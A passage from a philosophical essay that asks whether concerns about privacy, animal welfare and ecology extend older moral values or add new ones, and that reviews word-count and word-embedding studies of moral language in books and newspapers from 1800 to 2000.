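The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that these protections share no separate value. In her best-known example, a man keeps a pornographic picture locked in a wall safe because he wants nobody else to see it, and other people look at it through the wall with an X-ray device. Thomson thinks they invade his privacy by violating his property rights, because owning a thing includes a right to stop others from looking at it. Other invasions of privacy, in her view, violate rights that people have over their own persons, such as the right not to be looked at or listened to, which they usually waive when they go out in public. Torturing a man to learn his secrets violates his right not to be hurt.

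Thomson's "simplifying hypothesis" is that every violation of the right to privacy also violates some other right. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, this implies that people have a right to privacy because they have rights over their property and persons, not the other way around.

The hypothesis simplifies less than it appears to. A passer-by who looks at a bicycle does not wrong its owner, even if she would rather he didn't look. Most people don't take ownership to include a right to keep others from looking, and a society with no concern for privacy would have little reason to include one. The same is true of a right not to be listened to. If such rights are moved from "privacy" to "property" and "the person", the stranger's instructions will need to say less about privacy but more about the other two.

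Thomas Scanlon and James Rachels replied to Thomson in the same issue of the journal. Scanlon agreed with her that no single right covers every case, but he thought the various rights have a common source. Pomona College's *Scanlon on privacy* describes this source as people's interest in being able to go about their lives in some places without worrying about who is watching. Each society has conventions that mark out such places. On this view, ownership matters only because the conventions often follow it. A stranger who X-rays the safe in a hotel room intrudes on the guest, even though the guest owns neither the room nor the safe, and the safe may be empty.

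Rachels based the value of privacy on relationships. We behave differently with a spouse, a doctor and an employer, and we let each of them know different things about us. These differences partly define the relationships, so a person who could not control who saw and heard her would find it hard to be closer to one person than to another. *why is privacy important to us?*, a set of reading notes on Rachels, adds that privacy in this sense is an aspect of liberty.

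This interest is much older than the camera. When Mark Antony read one of Cicero's letters aloud in public in 44 BC, Cicero protested that this would end conversation between absent friends. Like Thomson, Scanlon and Rachels therefore explain privacy by other things people have long cared about, but they point to peace of mind and friendship rather than property and the person.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove doubts that privacy has a common core. He treats it as a family of problems that resemble one another in various ways, and he lists sixteen, including surveillance, blackmail, careless storage of data and interference in personal decisions. Many of these problems raise no new concern. A blackmailer makes threats to get money, and careless storage lets thieves empty bank accounts. People objected to threats and theft long before they spoke of a right to privacy. Surveillance is harder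 to explain this way.

### Observation that nobody discovers

Suppose a man watches his neighbour undress through a telescope every evening. He never enters her land, takes no pictures, tells nobody and dies without her finding out. Her property, reputation and peace of mind are unharmed. A person who cared only about injury, property and reputation would have no objection, however well he understood what telescopes can do. The judgment that the man wronged her therefore can't be derived from those older concerns alone, so it fails the derivability test.

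Scanlon could say that the man broke a convention that benefits everybody. As with Mill and the sheriff, this explains why there should be a rule but not why the woman in particular has a complaint. Singer's early view, on which we should satisfy as many preferences as possible, does better at first. The man frustrates her preference not to be watched, whether or not she ever knows. But his wish to watch counts too. If he shared the telescope with a thousand equally discreet friends, their wishes might together outweigh hers, and hardly anyone would think that this made it all right. People also seem to care that she should be the one to decide who sees her.

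A defender of simpler values can compare this judgment to the one about Haidt's brother and sister, which many people kept but could not defend, and suggest that we may object to the telescope only because most people who spy on their neighbours eventually do some harm. But the cases differ in consent, since the brother and sister both agreed to what they did and the woman would have refused. Someone who stops condemning the siblings because they consented has, if anything, more reason to keep condemning the man with the telescope.

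Concern about privacy is old. Rulings in the Mishnah, compiled in about AD 200, forbade a householder to make a window directly opposite his neighbour's across a shared courtyard, and later Jewish law treated looking into a neighbour's home as a kind of damage. In the English legend of Lady Godiva, a man called Tom goes blind for peeping at her as she rides naked through Coventry. People who told such stories were often thinking of modesty or the honour of a household, and might have minded less if somebody had spied on a merchant at his desk. Since then the concern has spread from bodies and homes to telephone calls and search histories, and has come to depend more on what the individual wants. This looks like what Ammann calls refinement, as when Clara decided that honesty ruled out more than telling lies.

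Extending privacy to personal data may have done more than refine an old value. People disagree about whether a company wrongs a man if it compiles a file on everything he buys, never uses it and then deletes it. The case does not involve modesty. Those who think the company wrongs him may now value control over information, much as people come to value money, for its own sake.

Privacy therefore seems to include a basic concern that does not reduce to harm or property, but most of that concern is old. The same concern may underlie the other hard cases. The patient who refuses a blood transfusion, the tramp and the woman at her window each have a say over something that other people would like to decide for them, and each case would look different if that person had agreed. If one concern covers all three, the stranger's instructions need to include it only once, though they would still have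 to specify which decisions belong to the person herself. Local conventions settle some of this, such as where people expect to be alone, but not whether a patient may refuse to be saved.

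## Are animal welfare and ecology extensions of older concerns or additions to them?

Animal welfare is easier than ecology to trace to older concerns, although people often describe the two as successive steps outward from humanity. Both gained mass support within the past two centuries. A concern for people's control over their own lives doesn't explain either one, because a calf cannot give or refuse consent and a salt marsh has no wishes. Anyone who objects to suffering already has most of what she needs to object to cruelty to calves, but it is much less clear which of her older concerns would lead her to protect a salt marsh.

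### Removing the species restriction

In 1789 Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, argued for protecting animals in a footnote to a book on law and punishment. He compared their treatment under English law to the legal treatment of slaves in many places. The French, he wrote, had already discovered that black skin is no reason to leave a person at the mercy of a tormentor, and people might one day see that having four legs or a tail is no better reason. Bentham then considered whether animals could be denied protection because they lack reason or speech. He replied that a full-grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby, and better company, so a rule based on these abilities would leave the baby unprotected too. He concluded that the question to ask is "Can they suffer?"

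Bentham already thought pain bad in itself, so he needed only the fact that animals feel pain to conclude that their suffering matters. His argument therefore passes the derivability test. He published it 33 years before Parliament passed its first law against cruelty to farm animals, so it was not made in hindsight. He still saw nothing wrong with eating animals, because he thought that they do not dread death in advance and that a butcher usually kills them faster than nature would, but he could find no reason to let people torment them.

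Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) made a similar argument to readers who already opposed racism and sexism. In its opening chapter, *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer takes human equality to be the principle that we should give similar interests the same weight, whoever has them. If equality depended on equal abilities, we would have to give it up, because people plainly differ in intelligence, in kindness and even in their capacity for pleasure and pain. Species is not part of the principle, so someone who wants to confine it to human beings has to add a restriction, which Singer calls speciesism.

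Equal weight can still lead to different treatment. In one of Singer's examples, a slap that makes a baby cry would hardly bother a horse, so it is worse to slap the baby. The stranger who reads our instructions could work this out, since he knows what horses and babies feel, and he needs no list of protected species. Britain's 2022 animal sentience law covers octopuses, crabs and lobsters because a review of about 300 studies found good evidence that they can suffer, and nobody had to acquire a new concern to include them.

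Most people have not gone as far as Singer. The main American law on laboratory animals leaves out rats and mice bred for research, and many people eat pigs but would be horrified to eat a dog. Someone with these views has to give each kind of animal a separate weight, so her values may be more complex than Singer's or than those of an ancestor who gave animals no thought.

The American philosopher Tom Regan extended a concern for rights instead. He argued in 1983 that any animal with desires, memories and a life that can go well or badly for it has rights, and that we may not use it merely as a means. If an experiment would kill a hundred monkeys but spare thousands of others a painful disease, Regan would forbid it. Singer might have to allow it, provided he would also allow it on human beings with similar mental capacities. They disagree about the monkeys just as Mill and his critics disagree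 about the sheriff and the tramp. Removing the species restriction therefore doesn't change the number of basic concerns, since a person who has one concern about welfare and another about rights can extend both to animals.

Altshuler, in *The Value of Nonhuman Nature*, summarizes Regan as arguing that hurting an animal wrongs it, and that only a right could explain how anyone can wrong it. An opponent can object that the idea of wronging someone already includes the idea of a right, so Regan assumes what he wants to prove. This is a problem if Regan hopes to convert people who deny that anyone can wrong a dog, but less of one if his readers already think so and have not noticed that this implies animals have rights.

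### Why people opposed cruelty

People who condemned cruelty to animals did not always do so for the animals' sake. William Hogarth's prints *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751) show a boy, Tom Nero, who tortures a dog and grows up to beat his horse and then murder his lover. The historian Macaulay joked that the Puritans hated bear-baiting because it gave the spectators pleasure, not because it gave the bear pain. Immanuel Kant held, as Altshuler explains, that cruelty to animals is wrong because it weakens traits we need to treat other people well.

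A campaigner against bear-baiting did not need to choose between these reasons, since they all supported the same law. But they don't all apply when the suffering happens out of sight. Hens caged in a shed have no spectators who might be corrupted, and their owner may be a gentle man who rarely goes inside. The European Union nevertheless banned the barest kind of battery cage from 2012, and hardly anyone thought the cages made egg farmers cruel to people. Concern for the animals themselves probably explains much more of the opposition to cruelty today than it did in Hogarth's day. But an early law against cruelty is weak evidence of which concern lay behind it.

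### Leopold's land ethic

Aldo Leopold, an American forester and conservationist, presented his land ethic as an extension of older ethics. In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), he described how ethics had spread over three thousand years to larger and larger groups of people. The next step would take in "soils, waters, plants, and animals", and humans would become ordinary citizens of a community they had tried to conquer. He held that an act is right when it tends to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the ...".

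In his 1980 article "Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair", the philosopher J. Baird Callicott denies that the land ethic is the next step after Singer's *Animal Liberation*. Extending rights from people to animals, then to plants and eventually to rocks, would add more individuals at each stage, whereas the land ethic values the ecological community as a whole and ranks its members by what they contribute to it. On this view, a honey bee matters more than a rabbit because so many plants depend on bees, even though the rabbit has the richer mental life. Shooting some deer may even be a duty where they are destroying a forest.

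Callicott finds support for this reading in Leopold's life. Leopold had hunted since boyhood, and he published stories about killing and eating game in the same book as the land ethic. He seems never to have worried about farm animals. If he had meant to extend a concern about suffering to more beings, he would have been either a fool or a hypocrite, and a hypocrite would have kept quiet about the hunting. Callicott thinks a different concern better explains Leopold's behavior. He also judges that the case for animals does not change the first principles of Western ethics, since it applies Bentham's old theory to factory farms and laboratories. Because Callicott is a critic of the animal movement, his judgment is good evidence that animal welfare is an extension of older concerns.

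Many environmental norms can be justified without the land ethic. The philosopher John Passmore argued in 1974 that people who poison rivers or use up resources injure their neighbours and descendants, which ordinary morality already forbids. People learned about harms they had not known of through ecology, much as doctors did through germ theory. We can tell whether anyone has acquired a new basic concern only from a case in which nature is damaged but no person or animal is harmed.

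### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan, described a case in which the last man alive after the collapse of the world system sets about destroying every living thing, animal or plant. No people will live after him, and the killing can be assumed to be painless. Routley expected readers to agree that the man acts wrongly.

According to Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, Routley meant the case to refute a principle of freedom that he thought was at the core of Western ethics. On this principle, people may do as they wish so long as they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. The last man meets both conditions, at least if painless killing does not count as harming an animal. If he still acts wrongly, the principle is false, and Routley concluded that we need a new, environmental ethic. Lamb points out that the case establishes little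 about this ethic except that it would have to supply environmental grounds for judging what people do. The case does not show that trees have rights or are valuable in themselves.

The animals also complicate the example, because Regan could condemn the last man for killing them, and so could a utilitarian who thought they had good lives ahead of them. In a clearer version, the only sentient creature left alive is a woman who has an hour to live and spends it burning down the last forest. Neither Singer nor Regan has any direct objection to this.

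G. E. Moore had tried a similar thought experiment in 1903. He asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as they could make it, with mountains, sunsets and stars, and the other a single heap of filth. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and rational to try to bring it about, although his teacher Henry Sidgwick had written that nobody would think so. Lamb reports that by 1912 Moore had changed his mind and held that nothing is good in itself unless it includes some feeling or other form of consciousness. This is a rare record of a careful thinker reconsidering the judgment behind the last-man case and dropping a basic concern. It is weak evidence, though, because Moore is only one philosopher and many environmental philosophers have kept the judgment he gave up.

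Altshuler gives several explanations of the intuition that don't require a new ethic. It may be a mere feeling, like some people's reluctance to take apart an old car. Readers may be unable to stop thinking about future generations, even when the story has none. Or they may be objecting as they would if the last man slashed Picasso's *Guernica*, in which case their concern is for beauty, which is hardly a new concern. Altshuler adds that many of his students see nothing wrong in most of the cases.

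Another explanation appeals to character. Hill (1983), in *Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments*, begins with a rich man who buys a house with a garden and a huge old avocado tree, cuts everything down and covers the ground with asphalt. Hill asks what sort of person would do that, and suggests it may be someone who lacks the traits on which humility and gratitude naturally rest. This explains why we think badly of the last man without assuming that trees have rights.

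But appealing to character may still require a new concern. If insensitivity to nature is bad because insensitive people treat others badly, it does not matter in the woman with an hour to live, who has nobody left to mistreat. If it is a defect even in her, then we care how people respond to living things apart from anybody's welfare, and we would have to tell the stranger so. Altshuler also doubts that gratitude can simply carry over from people to forests, because gratitude depends on the other's intentions and a forest has none. If John helps me move house and I learn that he only wanted to meet my friend, I feel less grateful.

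A dislike of pointless destruction may be a basic concern, but it is an old one. Deuteronomy forbids an army besieging a city to cut down its fruit trees. The reason it gives is practical, that soldiers can eat the fruit, but later rabbis developed the verse into a general ban on needless destruction. Ecology may have extended this old aversion to the destruction of things like wetlands, which most people used to think ugly and unhealthy. Leopold's concern for the stability of whole communities of plants and animals is harder to find in older Western sources, and it could hardly have taken its present form before a science existed to describe those communities.

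### Goats on San Clemente Island

By the 1970s, thousands of goats lived on San Clemente Island, off southern California. People had brought their ancestors there in the nineteenth century, and the goats had nearly wiped out several plants that grow nowhere else by eating them. When the US Navy, which owns the island, planned to shoot the goats, the Fund for Animals went to court. It later caught many of them with nets and flew them out by helicopter.

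An ethic of individual welfare counts what happens to each goat and to any people or other animals the goats affect, but it gives the plants no weight of their own. Sagoff (1984) reports in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics* that Singer thinks a tree has an interest in water only in the sense that a car has an interest in oil. Thousands of goats have lives to lose, and hardly anybody will ever see a San Clemente bush mallow, so a utilitarian would first try fencing the goats out, giving them contraceptives or moving them elsewhere. He might accept shooting them if they were about to strip the island bare and starve. Regan, who called the land ethic "environmental fascism", would not trade an individual goat's rights for the good of the island.

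The land ethic leads to the opposite conclusion. In Callicott's version, an individual becomes less precious as its species becomes more numerous, so one goat among thousands counts for little and one of the last bush mallows counts for a great deal. Callicott mentions free-roaming sheep as a possible threat to native plants, and he regards farm animals as living artifacts whose herds are as destructive to a landscape as a fleet of off-road vehicles. On this view, the Navy would have a duty to remove the goats, by shooting them if nothing else worked. The Navy removed the last goats in the early 1990s, and four of the island's plants recovered enough that the government took them off the endangered list in 2023.

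Almost nobody would apply the same reasoning to people. Callicott did, at least on paper, suggesting that there should perhaps be about twice as many humans as bears. He later wrote that the land ethic leaves ordinary human morality intact and gives it priority. This is far more plausible, but the resulting values take longer to describe. The stranger now has to know that ecosystems matter, that individual people matter in another way, and which comes first when they conflict.

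Sagoff tests the ethic of individual welfare by applying it to wild animals. A mouse may have a thousand young in her lifetime and a cod a million or more, but if the population is steady, on average only one survives to replace each parent. The rest starve, freeze or get eaten. Anyone who thinks we must relieve animal suffering wherever we easily can should worry more about forests than about farms. To show what this view implies, Sagoff proposes that we leave out surplus grain laced with contraceptives, heat the animals' dens and turn the national parks into well-run farms. He argues that a consistent follower of Singer must take these ideas seriously and an environmentalist must find them absurd, so nobody can be both.

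Singer's followers can reply that we understand ecosystems too poorly to improve the lives of the animals in them. This is a good reason to leave the parks alone for now, but idealized values depend on what we would want if we knew exactly what would happen. Even with that knowledge, most people would probably refuse to replace Yellowstone with a farm, including one where the animals were happy. They may value wildness for its own sake, or their concern for animals may be narrower than Bentham's, since, as Sagoff notes, cruelty outrages people partly because human beings inflict it. Either way, their values are more complicated than a concern to reduce suffering.

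### Jamieson's reconciliation

Jamieson (1998), in *Animal Liberation is an Environmental Ethic*, argues that the animal and environmental movements can share a theory of value. In this theory, beings that can suffer or enjoy their lives have primary value. A river has only derivative value, because it has no point of view from which things could go better or worse, and its value depends ultimately on its place in the lives of beings that do. People can still value a river intensely and for its own sake, as they do works of art. During the Second World War, the British moved paintings out of London, using resources that might have saved lives. Jamieson thinks this may well have been right, and that some natural features of Italy may be as important to preserve as Venice.

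Callicott, who had already published an attempt at a truce, agreed in his reply about how closely the two ethics are related and regretted the excesses of his "infamous essay" of 1980. The practical case for an alliance is strong. Jamieson's main example is raising beef, which harms cattle and also destroys forests and the wild animals that live in them.

However, Jamieson lists killing common animals to save a rare plant among several difficult issues that he cannot resolve. His theory allows someone to value the plant enough to outweigh the goats, but it does not determine whether she should. And although he calls the plant's value derivative, a person who values it for its own sake has a basic concern by the definition used here. Even if the stranger knew everything about goats and mallows, he could not predict her choice from her concern for animals alone. He would also have to know how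 much she cares about the plant. Jamieson has shown that a person can consistently have both concerns, but not that they are the same concern.

### Legal rights for nature

Some countries have written a concern for nature into law. Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature a right to exist and to maintain its vital cycles, and allows anyone to call on the authorities to enforce that right. In 2021 the Constitutional Court relied on these provisions to stop mining in the Los Cedros cloud forest. In New Zealand, a 2017 act made the Whanganui River, from the mountains to the sea, a legal person. Two guardians speak for it, one nominated by the government and one by the Māori tribes with interests in the river.

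American lawyers advised the Ecuadorian drafters, and the idea that a tree might have standing in court goes back at least to the law professor Christopher Stone in 1972. According to Sagoff, Stone saw it as continuing the progress by which societies had recognized the equality of black people, women and children. But the Ecuadorian constitution also calls nature Pacha Mama, the earth mother of the Andes, and Indigenous organizations campaigned for her rights. The Whanganui tribes regard their river as an ancestor and have a saying that means "I am the river, and the river is me". They had been protesting against the government's treatment of the river since the nineteenth century, and for them the act recognized a value they had never given up. Some societies evidently included rivers in their moral community long before Europeans considered doing so. This does not fit the idea that land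 comes last in a universal sequence.

If the value is old, its appearance in national law is weak evidence that people acquire new basic concerns as they learn more. It shows that a larger society can adopt, or at least respect, one group's concern. A New Zealand legislator could have voted for the act simply because earlier governments had broken their promises to the Māori, without caring about the river for its own sake. Legal personality is little evidence by itself, since companies have it too. And where people protect a river because they believe it is a living ancestor, they differ from their neighbours partly in what they believe exists, as with the Greeks and their gods.

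Buchanan and Powell would not count every such change as progress. They argue that rivers, mountains and organisms that cannot feel have no morally important interests of their own. Giving them standing can therefore be a moral error, at least when it places unacceptable burdens on beings who do have such interests. That condition matters because the burdens vary from case to case. It is hard to name anyone the Whanganui act seriously harmed, since it left existing private property rights in place. Stopping a mine may put poor people out of work, but it may also protect the water that other poor people drink. Buchanan and Powell's argument assumes that only beings with interests can matter for their own sake. Leopold knew that rivers feel nothing and would still have rejected that assumption.

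The two cases therefore support different answers. Jamieson says that someone who fails to value people or gorillas lacks objectivity, while someone who fails to value deserts lacks sensitivity. He can argue with the first person, who cares about her own pain and has to explain why a gorilla's is different. He can only take the second person camping, show her the night animals and the moonrise, and hope she comes to value the desert. She may come home unmoved without having made a logical mistake. Reflection that removes arbitrary exceptions would tend to lead people to care about animal welfare without adding to their basic concerns. It would not lead them to care about deserts unless they already cared about something similar, and people who do come to care about deserts have usually added to their values.

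## What do two centuries of books and newspapers show?

Repeated international polls on moral questions go back only to the 1980s, but the millions of books Google has scanned go back much further. If people gained or lost concerns between 1800 and 2000, the change may show in the words they wrote. Some researchers have measured which words occur together and others have counted words, and their results at first seem to contradict each other.

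### Words of concern

Leach, Kitchin and Sutton asked in *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment* (2023) whether English writers came to associate words of concern more closely with other beings. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers, like the coordinates of a point. A program adjusts the numbers until they predict which words appear near each other. Words that appear near similar words, such as "fork" and "knife", then point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures their similarity from −1 to 1.

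Other researchers had already used Google's collection of about eight million English books to make separate embeddings for each decade. Leach and colleagues chose 84 words in six groups: family members, the in-group ("neighbour"), outsiders ("foreigner"), marginalized people ("pauper"), animals and the environment. For each decade from the 1830s to the 1990s, they calculated each word's average similarity to 18 words of concern, such as "care" and "sympathy", and subtracted its average similarity to 11 words of indifference, such as "neglect".

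The scores rose modestly over time, with a standardized slope of 0.12. The differences between groups were mostly larger than this change. Over the whole period, family members scored highest (1.48) and outsiders lowest (−0.49), and animals (0.62) scored higher than marginalized people (0.29). The rise remained when Leach and colleagues controlled for the growing positivity of language in general, and they found a similar rise in fiction and in a smaller American collection balanced by genre.

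In general, the words with the lowest scores gained no more than those with the highest, a pattern that Leach and colleagues compare to a rising tide that lifts all boats. If the moral circle had simply expanded, we would expect the fastest growth at its edge. This did happen for marginalized people, who ended with about the same scores as the in-group. A general rise doesn't simplify anyone's values, since foreigners and sisters still need separate weights. The description of those values might get shorter only where one group catches up with another, as marginalized people did.

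### Universal and communal words

Jetter (2024), in *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism*, counted words in about 15 million books published between 1800 and 2000. The books were in American English, British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian, which Jetter treats as six languages. The words came from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which psychologists compiled to represent concerns about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Jetter calls the words for care and fairness universal, because they can apply to anybody, and the words for loyalty and authority communal, because they concern particular groups or relationships. The measure of universalism for each language and year is then:

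universalism = percentage of words that are universal − percentage of words that are communal

In American English, universal words fell from 0.39 percent of all words in the first decade to 0.33 percent in the last, while communal words rose from 0.65 to 0.72 percent. Universalism therefore fell from −0.26 to −0.39. Universal words became rarer in all six languages, and communal words became more common in all but German and Italian.

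Jetter reports that universalism fell by two to three standard deviations in each language. The standard deviation here measures only how much the figure varied over the same two centuries, so the result shows that the decline was fairly steady, not how large it was. Anything that falls in a straight line for 201 years drops by about 3.3 of its own standard deviations between the first decade and the last, however small the fall. The share of universal words in American books fell by 15 percent. By comparison, Jetter found that the share was 19 percent lower in Donald Trump's 2017 inaugural address than in Barack Obama's 2013 address.

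In the second half of the twentieth century, universalism rose again in American English, British English, French and Italian. Jetter suggests that this rise explains why people who lived through those decades tend to believe the moral circle is expanding. In the published version, Jetter (2025) also finds the long decline in Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. The evidence for these languages is thinner, since Google's collection has only 84 Hebrew books from 1800 to 1819.

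Jetter also tested whether reasoning makes people more universalist, using words such as "because" and "effect" as a sign of reasoning. When these words became more common, so did both universal and communal words. Jetter finds a stronger link with communal words, so universalism fell on balance. But "because" is a poor measure of reflection, since it is common in both chemistry textbooks and racist pamphlets.

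### How both results can hold

Suppose the word "sympathy" appears 1,000 times in books from the 1830s, 20 of them near the word "pauper". In the same quantity of text from the 1990s, it appears only 800 times, but 40 of those are near "pauper". Jetter would correctly record a fall of a fifth in the use of this word, and Leach and colleagues would correctly record a closer association between sympathy and paupers.

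Jetter's measure also falls whenever communal words become more common, whatever writers use them to say. The sentence "The nation must protect every immigrant family" contains three communal words and only one universal word, so it counts against universalism even though its writer wants to protect outsiders. A writer who wants compassion only for his own countrymen still uses a universal word, "compassion." Jetter's count can't refute the idea of an expanding circle because it doesn't measure whom writers were concerned about. Leach and colleagues' measure comes closer to doing so, but it doesn't show what anyone wanted to do for the paupers.

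The lists also count words used in senses that have nothing to do with morality. Universal words make up 1.53 percent of Spanish books but only 0.31 percent of British ones, and this fivefold gap presumably doesn't reflect an equally large difference in morality. One of the most common terms on the Spanish list is "derecho", which can mean a right but also "law", "straight" or "right-hand".

The mix of published books also changed. In the early nineteenth century, about one word in 100 in American books was religious, compared with one in 435 in the 1990s. If fewer books are sermons, the word "compassion" will probably appear less often, even if readers are as compassionate as ever. But Jetter found the same decline in fiction alone, so the mix of books is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

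### Vocabularies that moved separately

Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, tracked different moral vocabularies separately in English-language books from 1900 to 2007, using 304 words and word stems, mostly from the same dictionary. They scored each term 100 in the year it was used most, then averaged the terms in each set. A rare word therefore counts as much as a common one, whereas common words dominate Jetter's totals.

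| Vocabulary | Course from 1900 to 2007 |
|---|---|
| Harm | Fell gently until about 1960, apart from rises around the world wars, then rose steeply from about 1980 |
| Fairness | Roughly flat, then fell from the late 1970s |
| Loyalty | Rose fairly steadily over the century as a whole |
| Authority | Fell until about 1950, rose to a peak in the late 1960s, then fell |
| Purity | Fell steeply until about 1980, then rose |
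| General moral words, such as "good" and "evil" | Fell steeply until about 1980, then rose |

The result for fairness means little, because when Wheeler and colleagues randomly split the fairness words in half, the halves tended to move in opposite directions. This is also a problem for Jetter, since nearly half of the universal words are fairness words.

The books don't show the shift that the surveys of sexual and family norms suggested, in which people relied less on purity and authority and more on harm, fairness and liberty. Purity words declined for most of the century but became more common again after 1980, when acceptance of homosexuality was growing fastest in the polls. Loyalty words were more common at the end of the century than at the start.

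One explanation is that people use a moral word more when they disagree about the concern it names. Authority words peaked in the late 1960s, and the peak was sharpest for words such as "rebel", "defy" and "dissent". Few people would describe that period as a high point of respect for authority. If writers use these words both to defend a concern and to attack it, we can't tell from word frequency whether people came to care less about purity or authority.

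The vocabularies followed separate courses, which counts slightly against the idea that moral change follows a single dimension, such as a steady move from the group to the individual. This can't show whether the number of moral concerns grew or shrank, because Wheeler and colleagues tracked a fixed set of vocabularies and could not have discovered a new one.

### Concept creep

Harm words may have become more common since 1980 partly because their meanings have broadened, which Haslam calls concept creep. Concepts such as abuse, bullying and trauma have spread to milder cases and to new kinds of conduct. People began to speak of bullying in offices, for example, as well as in playgrounds. Haslam attributes this broadening to a growing sensitivity to harm.

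Concept creep need not involve a new basic concern. Someone who opposes abuse because it damages children, and who learns that ignoring a small child can do as much damage as hitting her, has a good reason to call neglect a form of abuse. This change passes the derivability test. Other people may have learned nothing new but become less willing to tolerate minor harms. They now give harm more weight against things like discipline or free speech, but their basic concerns have not changed.

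Concept creep also makes the counts harder to interpret, because a word that covers more cases will usually appear more often. In *Prejudice and Victimization Themes in New York Times Discourse*, Rozado found that words such as "racism", "sexism" and "bullying" became more common in the newspaper between 1970 and 2018, especially in the last decade of that period. The National Association of Scholars, an American advocacy group, published the study. The counts could reflect more prejudice, less tolerance of it, or broader meanings for the words.

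### When words change their meaning

A more general problem with fixed word lists is that many of the words did not always have moral meanings. Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, used embeddings for each decade from the 1800s to the 1990s to see when words acquired those meanings. They measured whether a word was closer in each decade to the average position of 1,930 modern moral words or to that of a set of neutral words.

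Two hundred years ago, "discrimination" usually meant telling things apart, such as one fruit from another. It came to mean unjust treatment only later. In the 1900s "worth" was associated with currencies such as rubles and livres, and by the 1950s with "treasure" and "dignity". In a newer and longer edition of the Moral Foundations Dictionary, Ramezani and colleagues found 396 words whose meanings had become markedly more moral since 1800, and 290 whose meanings had stayed much the same. Typically, a word began with a concrete meaning, which people then extended to morality by metaphor.

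A researcher who counts modern moral words in a book from 1800 will therefore count some that had no moral meaning at the time. This exaggerates the amount of moral language in early books and could explain part of the decline that Jetter found. She will also miss words that used to express moral approval but no longer do. In *Pride and Prejudice* (1813), Mr Collins praises Lady Catherine's condescension, by which he means her kindness to people of lower rank. Missing such words understates the amount of moral language in early books, and it is hard to say which error is larger.

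This problem affects Leach and colleagues' study less, because its embeddings reflect how people used each word in each decade. But its words for concern include "concerning", which often just means "about", and "concern", which can mean a business. Its words for marginalized people include "disabled", which writers in the 1830s often applied to ships. Some of the growth in the association could come from changes in what these words meant.

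### Moral histories of 20,000 concepts

Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues introduced HistMoral in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* (2026). The system estimates how strongly people associated a concept with morality at different times. They applied it to more than 20,000 concepts in a collection of American texts from the 1850s to the 2000s, and to *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007.

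HistMoral is based on experiments in which people see a word and name the first words that come to mind. A concept's moral relevance is the share of these answers that are moral terms. If people give 100 answers to "smoking", and 20 of them are moral terms such as "bad", its moral relevance is 0.2. Moral polarity measures how favourable the moral answers are. With P favourable and N unfavourable moral answers out of T answers in all, it is (P − N)/2T + ½. If 5 of the 20 moral answers are favourable and 15 are unfavourable, the polarity is 0.45, just below the neutral value of 0.5.

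Nobody ran such experiments in 1850, so Ramezani and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the modern scores from how recent texts use each word, then applied it to older texts. On 937 words, its predictions of moral relevance had a correlation of 0.67 with the scores from human associations. This is respectable, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and the test covers only present-day usage. The estimates for the past can be checked indirectly. For instance, the estimated moral relevance of "Axis" jumps in the 1940s, when the Axis powers were at war with the United States, and again in the 2000s, after George W. Bush spoke of an "axis of evil".

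The article compares 117 categories of concepts, but it does not report how many concepts gained moral relevance and how many lost it. Diseases and supernatural beings, such as gods and ghosts, both had high moral relevance, which rose over the period for diseases and fell for supernatural beings. The individual concepts that gained the most were mainly connected with major political events and movements.

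Ramezani and colleagues have published their scores, so anyone could make the overall count, but it would not show whether values became simpler. Cholera, measles and hepatitis would count as three concepts even if a single concern explained people's attitudes to all three, while slavery would count as one. The scores for diseases may also be partly due to the word list, because the Moral Foundations Dictionary includes "disease" among its purity words. If someone sees "cholera" and thinks "disease", the measure counts that as a moral response, although the person may not be judging anybody.

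A concept can also become much more moralized without anyone acquiring a new basic concern. Ramezani and colleagues' examples of moralization include smoking and nuclear weapons. People in 1850 had no opinion about nuclear weapons, but many objected to killing civilians and would have objected to the bomb once they heard it described. Similarly, supernatural beings could lose moral relevance because fewer people believe in them.

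None of these measures can show whether a newly moralized topic reflects a new basic concern. *MFTCXplain* (2025), which presents annotated texts for testing how language models reason about hate speech, questions even the assumption that frequent use of words tied to one part of morality shows concern with that part. Even if that assumption were safe, we would know only that people cared about a topic, not whether they cared about it for the sake of something else.

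### A study of reasons

To detect a new basic concern, a researcher would have to look at the reasons people give and what they say when somebody answers those reasons. Parliamentary debates are a promising source because speakers reply to each other and the records cover a long period. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how languages change, draws on about 45 million documents from five parliamentary traditions between 1803 and 2026.

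The researcher would choose some topics where the modern norm seems easy to derive from older concerns, such as smoking near children, and some where this is disputed, such as privacy and wild places. Coders who did not know the date of a speech would record which value each argument appeals to, what the speaker demands and who would benefit. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) already marks up texts similarly, but it sorts values under the same six headings that Strimling and colleagues used. The new study would need an open list, because coders limited to those six would have to file any new concern under an existing heading.

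The coders would also record where each speaker's reasons stop. Suppose a member of parliament opposes draining a salt marsh because the village behind it would flood. If a minister promises a sea wall and she still objects, she must have another reason, perhaps that the birds would starve. If the minister then offers the birds another marsh and she still says this one should be left alone, she seems to value the marsh for itself. If speakers in earlier decades never stopped at a reason of this kind, on any subject, that would be evidence of a new basic concern.

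The researcher could then count the different stopping points in each decade. She would need to compare equal numbers of speeches, because a larger sample will nearly always contain more kinds of reason. If reflection simplifies values, the count should fall as people keep arguing about a topic, and if reflection elaborates them, it should stay high or rise.

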